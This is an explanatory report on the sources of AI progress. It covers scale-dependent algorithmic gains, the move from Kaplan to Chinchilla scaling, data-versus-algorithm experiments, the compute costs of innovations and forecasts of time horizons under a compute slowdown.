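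At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the extrapolated gap is about 77×, far more than the 7× to 10× gain that Ho and colleagues' regression attributed to the transformer. Their regression gave nearly the same gain at every scale. Droppo and Elibol's earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do.

The modern and Retro transformers have nearly equal exponents, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes made after 2017 as scale-invariant. That is reasonable within the range they tested. But if the small gap between the exponents (0.093 and 0.089) is real, extrapolating from 10¹⁵ to 10²² FLOP would roughly double the modern transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in exponent between transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD, although the SGD runs were less stable.

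All of these models predicted text poorly. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.5%, and at a loss of 4.4, where the gap was 29×, about 1.2%. The widening of the gap was therefore measured directly only among very weak models, and the figures for useful models are extrapolations.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The second scale-dependent change is the move from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and training text to the more balanced advice behind Chinchilla. It involves no new kind of network. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traces the mistake in the earlier advice to the use of small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (which represent tokens), and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of every run.

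To calculate what the mistake cost, they assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the true loss and that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule:

N = 3.6×10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6×10⁴ × C^0.27

At 1.3×10²² FLOP, this rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The best division of the same compute is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By the loss formula, a developer who divided compute in the best way could have matched the first model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

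The two rules recommend nearly the same model at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and diverge as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives these gains from correcting the division:

| Compute used under the Kaplan rule | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 46× |

The larger figures probably overstate the historical gains, because developers didn't follow the rule exactly. At Gopher's compute of about 5×10²³ FLOP, the rule recommends a model with about 720 billion parameters trained on 115 billion tokens, and rebalancing would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 13. DeepMind made Gopher less than half that size, and by the same formula a balanced run would have cut compute by a factor of only about four. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many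 developers used.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then combined the gains at 1.3×10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute used by a typical notable model in 2023. The total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360×. The last column gives each change's share of that total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer following Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
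| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The 2.6× figure combines the measured 1.33× for the changes after 2017 with a factor of 2, taken from earlier studies, for mixture of experts. This design splits parts of a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so the model can have more parameters without more computation per token.

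The 352× and 3.7× are factors of a single extrapolated gap of about 1,300× between the curves for the LSTM and the Retro transformer, both trained with a good balance of model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues used the rebalancing formula to divide this gap between the new architecture and the new rule. An error in the formula would raise one factor and lower the other, but it wouldn't change the total or the 88%.

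The total is much lower at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9×, then multiplied it by other studies' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenization. This gave about 76×, though they consider the data and tokenization figures highly uncertain. They estimate that algorithms improved efficiency only about 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, while Moore's law would have given 32-fold over ten years.

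The 3,360× total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenization, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the difference. The 3,360× total corresponds to 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023.

Like Byrnes, they argue that a few such innovations could make the overall trend look smooth. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1× a year, so an innovation whose gain depends on compute becomes more valuable at a similarly steady rate.

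### How far the curves can be extended

The largest LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP. To match a transformer trained with 1.3×10²² FLOP, the fitted LSTM curve has to extend to about 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude past the data. The transformer curve has to extend about five orders of magnitude past its data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, writing about an earlier version of the experiments, described the researchers as "heroically extrapolating". He pointed out that whether gains depend on scale might itself depend on the scale examined.

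Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the exponents by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let the whole curve shift, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first test is more informative because the second also changes the predicted loss within the measured range. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total. The assumed floor on the loss mattered much less.

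The curves fit the measured points closely, so statistical error is a smaller concern than how well the models represent each design at its best. The LSTM had one layer, which did better than two at every size the researchers checked. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing the data, because dropout raised the LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in their test.

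They tuned learning rates the same way for the LSTMs and the transformers, trying eight values at each of 11 sizes in short trial runs. But they didn't search widely over other settings at every size, and few researchers have ever studied how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might lower the LSTM's loss or change its exponent. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently much worse than AdamW for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. If LSTMs have similar undiscovered settings, the 3,360× figure is too high.

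The estimate could also be too low, because all the runs used 128-token passages, which may have hidden part of the transformer's advantage on longer text.

Exponents vary between studies, which is another source of doubt. Gundlach and colleagues' transformer exponent of 0.093 is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found when splitting text the same way, but Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies 0.154. The gap between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested both designs on the same text, which removes much of this problem, but the difference between the designs might not be the same with other text.

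The total also depends on the compute level chosen. The figure of 1.3×10²² FLOP comes from a trend line through notable models of all sizes, and GPT-4 used about 1,500 times more in the same year. Extending the curves to GPT-4's compute would multiply the total by roughly 11.

These sensitivities help explain why the numbers differ across commentary on the work. The version that Ho discussed in February 2026 had gaps of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, and a total of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP. The newest curves would give about 6,600× at 10²³ FLOP.

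Ho finds the argument plausible but not conclusive. The yearly rate, 2.23× in the version he read, is far below his own estimate of 10×, though he thinks the two numbers measure somewhat different things. He also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms alone would not explain. He thinks better data is a more likely cause. Gundlach told him that a shortage of compute had kept the project small, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Repeating them with a hundred or a thousand times more compute would test the extrapolation directly.

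### The choice of reference algorithm

If an innovation is scale-dependent, the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithms but increasing amounts of compute.

The series' algorithmic efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, doubling about every 17 months. This apparent improvement requires no new ideas, because the gap between the two designs widens as compute grows. The same models have a constant 2× advantage over ordinary "dense" transformers, which use all of their parameters for every token, so the growth rate measured against those is zero.

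Both measurements are correct. The first measures how much compute an LSTM would need to match each new model, and the second measures the same for a dense transformer. A developer who already uses transformers gains nothing from the 63% beyond what it gains by buying more compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that someone can keep measuring rapid progress from a fixed starting point even when developers are gaining nothing new.

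The same problem affects estimates of effective compute. If a developer multiplies its training compute by 4.1 and counts a further 1.63-fold efficiency gain relative to LSTMs, its effective compute appears to rise 6.7-fold. Relative to last year's transformer, it has risen 4.1-fold. The larger number is valid relative to LSTMs, but it credits algorithms with an increase that came entirely from hardware and money.

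*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article by the research organisation Forethought, compares algorithmic gains under growing and fixed training compute. It uses the earlier version of the estimates, which gave a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 for models that followed the growth in compute. For models held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155×, so the doubling times are about 7 and 13 months respectively. Even the slower rate overstates progress after 2017 at that scale, because most of the 155× comes from the single step from LSTMs to transformers.

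### Sorting innovations by how they scale

Before Gundlach and colleagues published their results, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025) sorted algorithmic innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even do harm, until a training run is large enough. Using published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimated that the biggest gains came from compute-dependent innovations.

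The estimate for the transformer comes from the 2017 machine translation experiments in which it first appeared. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7×10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a transformer that took 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well, a gain of about 23×. A larger transformer matched a group of older models with about 50 times less compute. The estimated gain from mixture of experts is 7× to 11×, compared with 1.7× each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization.

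The upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million hours of chip time, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.8 million. The two differ in many other ways, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge. The lower figure comes from a controlled comparison and is more reliable.

They also ran experiments on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 training steps, and the gain was the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took. The three attention methods in the table change how a transformer calculates attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. FlashAttention calculates the same result while moving less data on the chip. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares part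 of the calculation to save memory.

| Innovation | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
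| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

These results only weakly support the groups proposed by Sanderson and colleagues, who regard them as confirmation because the first three innovations helped at both sizes and the last two improved with size. The combined gain from the supposedly independent innovations fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and neither of the dependent innovations gave a gain at either size. The two sizes are too close to show what happens at large scale, and none of the runs came near the 600,000 steps that full training of the larger model requires.

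Sanderson and colleagues also report a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model. By their definition, the gain should be above 1, because the model reached a lower loss with sparse attention than the baseline ever did.

These experiments also show less overlap between innovations than Gundlach and colleagues found. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger one, slightly above the gains of 3.48× and 1.80× from using all three together. Overlap therefore seems to depend on which innovations researchers combine, and the gap Gundlach and colleagues found between multiplied and combined gains is not a general correction factor.

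The two groups disagree most about mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2× gain because several published comparisons found a gain of about 2× or less. Forethought cites two scaling-law studies that found much larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. The two studies conflict, since the larger gain occurs at the smaller scale. If the 7× figure were right, the total in 2023 would be about 12,000×, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of it.

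There is less evidence about training after pre-training. Reasoning models improve through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward correct answers. A model that almost never answers correctly gets few rewards to learn from, so Forethought expects such training to work badly below a certain scale. It also notes that nobody has measured a compute-equivalent gain for this training as a function of compute. Ho cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, as a scale-dependent gain would.

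Gains from algorithms can also shrink as training compute grows. Ho cites a remark by Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. An estimate based on small experiments could therefore include innovations that contribute little to the largest models.

### Whether scaling shaped the search

Gundlach and colleagues' results describe the algorithms that researchers happened to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing. Economists call this directed technical change, in which people look for inventions that use whatever is becoming abundant. Unlike a laboratory with a fixed budget, one that expects ten times more compute next year has a reason to look for methods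 that work well at that scale, and it can test them.

If training compute stopped growing, the effect on progress would depend on why researchers have found algorithms that work best at large scale. If these are the only good ones available, progress would slow sharply. If researchers found them because they were looking for them, a laboratory with fixed compute might instead find methods that make better use of small runs. Cunningham and his co-authors say academic groups already do this to some extent.

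The history of the two scale-dependent changes only partly supports the suggestion. The transformer was already about 20 times as efficient as earlier systems in a 2017 run of 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP, so its inventors could see its value without anticipating much larger runs. The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's fits the suggestion better. The older rule wasted almost no compute between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and wasted a lot only above that, so few people had much reason to look for the mistake until training runs had grown.

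There is also some evidence of large gains at small scale. Cunningham and his co-authors report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, yet this gain is far larger than the 76× that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for small runs from 2012 to 2023. The figures are not directly comparable, because training time also falls when engineers use chips more fully, and Gundlach and colleagues' study does not cover innovations since 2023.

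## How much of the algorithmic share is better data

Gundlach and colleagues compared their models on the same text, so their gains come from changes to the models and the training method. Developers have also improved the training text. Estimates based on released models count both gains as software progress, but a better corpus (the text a developer trains on) differs from a better algorithm in how long the gain lasts and who can copy it. In the most direct experiment so far, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in small pre-training runs since 2019.

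### Why loss cannot separate data from algorithms

A model's loss on a test text depends on how well the model learns and on how closely its training text resembles the test. Ho and colleagues scored models mainly on Wikipedia articles, so their regression counts the gain from adding Wikipedia to the training data as algorithmic progress. A developer who adds textbooks and worked mathematics may get a far more useful model that scores hardly any better on Wikipedia, so the regression misses most of that gain. Their formula's separate term for data efficiency doesn't solve this, because its value is unstable and a better algorithm can raise it too.

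Testing each model on text held out from its own corpus doesn't work either, because some text is easier to predict. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Beren Millidge notes that good models often predict mathematics and code better than random web pages. A mathematics textbook has a regular structure, while a blogger may choose words unpredictably. A developer who switched from web pages to mathematics could therefore report a lower loss without any advance in algorithms.

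Low loss also doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it has read. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models that saw a fact in identical wording, even 100 times, often couldn't answer questions about it, while models that saw it rewritten in varied forms could.

The newest public loss figures have the same limitation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Better algorithms, more compute or training data with more code in it could each produce this fall. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to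 long-term research and investment in compute. He also warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on.

Researchers therefore compare datasets with downstream tests, which measure useful abilities, such as answering questions. They also have to hold later training fixed, because it can raise benchmark scores without any change in the corpus or the loss.

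### The argument that data accounts for most of it

In August 2025, Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress, an argument that Steven Byrnes took up in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says the two have practically identical architectures and training setups, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He expects Llama 2 would still be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability that nobody tests.

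His 2026 essay explains how better data can look like a saving in compute. A model learns common patterns first and rare ones later. General web text includes some advanced mathematics, but only a very large model trained on a great deal of text learns much of it. In a corpus made mostly of mathematics, the same patterns are common, so a much smaller model can learn them. An outside observer who sees the small model match the large one infers a better algorithm.

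Millidge also points to spending on data. He estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers. He concedes that developers spend much more on compute. He thinks algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025, through reinforcement learning and new attention designs, but he adds that reinforcement learning became practical partly because better data had already made models good enough to earn some rewards.

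This evidence is suggestive but doesn't measure data's share. Qwen3's corpus was both larger and better targeted than Llama 2's, so comparing them doesn't separate quantity from quality, and Millidge says his view rests mostly on experience.

On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated to specific changes in models and training. This might seem to leave little for better data, but both estimates come from loss, which misses much of what better data does. Alex Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, replied in an online discussion of Millidge's essay that their study doesn't claim to explain improvements in capability more broadly. Millidge was also writing about a later period, roughly 2022 to 2025, while Gundlach and colleagues' largest gain came from the transformer, which appeared in 2017.

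The NanoGPT speedrun, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, offers a better reply to Millidge. Volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible and may change only the training approach, not the task. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain. Part of this comes from using the chips more fully rather than from needing fewer operations, and methods tuned to one small model may not carry over to large ones. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that researchers had few algorithmic gains left to find.

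### Old and new recipes on old and new data

To settle the question, Millidge proposed training a 2022 and a 2025 architecture with the same compute, each on both 2022 and 2025 data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and an open model recipe that represented the publicly known methods of the time, including the architecture, the rule for adjusting parameters and the learning-rate schedule. They then trained models that paired recipes with data from both earlier and later years, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

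The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newer corpora are drawn from much larger collections of web pages and filtered with more elaborate methods, such as a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model's performance. Patel and Han scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They repeated runs with different random seeds because benchmark scores are noisier than loss.

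The results at 10¹⁹ FLOP were:

| Factor | 2019 version | 2025 version | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0× | 66% |
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7× | 34% |

Patel and Han summarize this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is the ratio of the two factors. On the logarithmic scale that most estimates use, data contributes about 1.9 times as much as models.

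Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, while multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44×. The two results can differ because the same rise in score may be worth more or less compute depending on the starting score.

Patel and Han conclude that data and model recipe affect scores mostly independently, because the sum of their effects explains 88% of the variance. If that holds, the order of the changes hardly matters, and there is little interaction for the Shapley value to divide between them.

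But a high percentage doesn't rule out a large interaction. Suppose a model scores 0 with neither improvement, 1 with either one and 3 with both. Each improvement adds twice as much when the other is present, yet a simple sum still explains about 95% of the variance.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Developers often pick training data by testing which text raises benchmark scores, so newer datasets may suit tests like those in OLMES especially well. The gains on those tests are real but may be much smaller on other tasks.

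A training recipe can also work better on some datasets than on others. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of baseline models for comparing datasets, uses the same recipe for every dataset. The recipe's settings came from experiments on two corpora and may suit those two better than the rest. Similarly, a 2019 recipe may need different settings to get the most from 2025 data, so part of the measured gap between recipes may come from poor tuning.

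### Why the yearly gain is so small

A gain of 1.57× a year means that efficiency doubles about every 18 months. This is much slower than the eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues estimated, or the gains of roughly 3× a year in several later studies. Part of the difference is that Patel and Han measured only pre-training and only public methods and data, so they left out reinforcement learning and anything that companies keep secret. Their largest runs also used only about 1/30,000 as much compute as GPT-3.

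Patel and Han also argue that compute savings are the wrong measure of what model research achieved, because its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible. As runs grow, the signals that adjust the parameters can explode or vanish, and the hardware can run out of memory. They cite Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which develops this view with several examples.

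Query-key normalization limits the size of the numbers a transformer compares when it calculates attention. It barely changes the loss of small models, but without it large runs can become unstable. Millidge estimates that the largest dense models have hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion. Other designs reduce the memory traffic that builds up as a model reads longer passages.

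He suspects that these obstacles are rarely absolute, but begin as small inefficiencies that grow with scale. Removing one therefore often helps a large model much more than a small one. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would measure only the small model's gain, so the 3.7× for model recipes probably understates their value to the largest developers.

### Whether data matters less in larger runs

The 12.0× for data may not hold at scale either. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which can store little and waste capacity on poor text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Heavy filtering leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget would have to train on the same text dozens of times. They say this gives worse results than using a larger, less selective corpus. Frontier developers make the shortage worse by training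 on up to 100 times as much text as they would under Hoffmann and colleagues' balance, to get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

However, the size of newer corpora should matter more as runs grow. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so the advantage of newer corpora at that scale would come almost entirely from quality. A run of 10²² FLOP would need about 180 billion tokens, and a developer who had only OpenWebText would have to train on it 20 times.

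Some larger experiments have found that the choice of corpus still matters. *Physics of Language Models* reports Nvidia's results for models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The average score on ten tasks was 53.2 with the public corpus FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with the public corpus DCLM, and 60.1 with Nvidia's own filtered corpus. This spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper studies.

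By the 6ND rule, each of these runs took about 4.8×10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as Patel and Han's largest. Data quality still mattered at that scale, but the results don't express the gain in compute, so we can't tell from them whether the 12.0× would grow or shrink with scale. The largest known training run used about 10,000 times as much compute as each of these runs.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares two data recipes by training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each. The newer recipe scored higher on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gains in code and mathematics. Its corpus is 60% synthetic text, and code and mathematics each make up at least 15%. This fits Millidge's account, in which a corpus improves a model mainly at the tasks the corpus contains.

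### What changes if the gains come from data

An estimate of how fast the compute needed for a capability has fallen is the same whether data or algorithms caused the fall, but the cause affects whether the trend can continue. A better architecture keeps working in every later run, but the stock of human-written web text is limited. Patel and Han note that filtering can improve a fixed stock only so far. If synthetic data can't extend it, the main source of pre-training gains would stall. They didn't test synthetic data and say they have no active reason to expect a stall.

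Synthetic data is easiest to make where a computer can check the answers. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, gives the example of generating many math problems and keeping only those with verified solutions. Few other kinds of work are as easy to check.

Better algorithms can also let a model learn more from a limited corpus. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens and allowed as much compute as was useful. A recipe with stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its training text, did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 2.29 times as much text. A more elaborate recipe matched the standard one with 5.17 times as much. The paper's fitted curves suggest that these gains stay constant as the corpus grows, but the fits are noisy and 200 million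 tokens is a tiny corpus by current standards.

Data gains also spread differently, because a developer can keep a corpus secret and still lose much of its value to distillation. *Transformer* reports that distillation can effectively multiply a smaller company's compute severalfold. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel argued that it also explains why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A model's answers reveal little about its architecture or training settings, so he reasons that followers would take longer to catch up if those were driving progress. This evidence is indirect, since developers also publish many of their architectures, which followers can copy.

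A corpus also has a narrower effect than an architecture. Patel describes developers hiring hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for a single skill, such as drafting legal documents or polishing Word files. A better architecture can help with all these skills at once, but a developer that relies on data has to pay for each new skill.

That work may become cheaper if AI systems can do it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, has noted that many past improvements to corpora are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. Progress that came mostly from data could then speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

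## How new algorithms are found, and how soon others find them

The estimates so far treat compute and algorithms as separate causes of progress. But developers also use compute to find new algorithms, so some of the progress credited to algorithms may have depended on growth in compute.

Compute contributes to algorithmic progress most directly through experiments. Researchers rarely know beforehand whether an idea will work, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more compute lets them test more ideas. Developers also need compute to train larger models, which is the only way to find out which ideas still work at scale. Some ideas are worth using only with enough compute. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and a method for spreading one model across thousands of chips helps only developers who have that many.

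If these links are strong, algorithmic progress will slow when growth in compute slows. A logarithmic or Shapley split can't show this, because it takes the algorithms as given.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop past innovations. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP needed to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations. He also recorded the researchers' hardware capacity, the number of operations per second their chips could perform.

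The two measures can differ widely. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. They may still need many chips. For example, a 2022 method for saving memory during training took a negligible number of operations, but the researchers tested it on hardware equivalent to about 350 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres.

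These are some of Barnett's estimates for innovations that did need training runs:

| Innovation | Published | Compute for the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0×10¹⁹ FLOP |
| AdamW | November 2017 | 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | March 2022 | 1.05×10²³ FLOP |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2×10²⁰ FLOP |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | April 2024 | 3.9×10²³ FLOP |
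| Multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method from DeepSeek | May 2024 | 1.6×10²³ FLOP |

Excluding the nine innovations that used almost no compute, the compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money on each innovation. But the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so the experiments behind a typical published innovation became smaller relative to the models that used it.

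Barnett then calculated that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would limiting each team to eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's own data give a reason to doubt this for newer ideas. All eight innovations from 2024 used more than 2.7×10²¹ FLOP, and seven of them used more than 6×10²², about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. The innovations that would have been possible under a limit at GPT-2's level were mostly older ones. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation that needs training runs will take 10²⁴ FLOP.

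His totals also leave out failed experiments, because papers rarely report them. A compute limit that allowed the successful experiment but not the earlier failures could still prevent the discovery. The totals exclude the compute used for the earlier work an innovation builds on and for most later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with less compute could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner or look for different kinds of ideas. The compute that successful papers used may therefore be more or less than discovery requires.

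### How much research compute goes to final training runs

Company accounts include spending on failed experiments, which papers leave out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this with spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

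| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77% to 90% of the spending paid for testing algorithms, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments fail and chips sit idle between them, so research uses chips less fully than a final run does and probably accounts for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

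The OpenAI figure comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Even with these uncertainties, final runs account for a minority of the spending at all three companies.

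Anthropic's accounts are less detailed. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, but doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

### What happens if growth in compute slows

These budgets show that companies consider experiments worth buying, but not how much algorithmic progress would slow if they bought fewer. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that experiment compute limits algorithmic progress. They used this assumption to forecast the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model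 completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

They first assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and they estimate it at about 0.45. They then use a standard economic equation for the production of ideas, with experiment compute as the only input. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows at r times the rate of experiment compute, where r is a constant. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the formula becomes:

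growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

Halving the growth of R&D compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. When r is 1, half of compute's effect comes from larger training runs and half from the algorithms that experiments produce.

To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which the press reported in 2025. In their forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its earlier rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. They forecast a model with a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps to its earlier trend. The one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the earlier trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

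There was no sign of a slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each came in several sizes trained with the same methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced size and data. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the estimated delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

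This test covers the effect of training compute on time horizons, but not the assumption that algorithms follow experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues say they adopted that assumption mainly because it is plausible and keeps the formula simple. Past data can't easily test it, because compute, research staff and algorithms all grew together.

The forecast depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows when the growth of compute slows. Algorithms are estimated to have improved 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold, and to have contributed about half of the growth in effective compute. If they kept improving at that rate regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about a quarter, not by half.

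### Researchers' labour as an input

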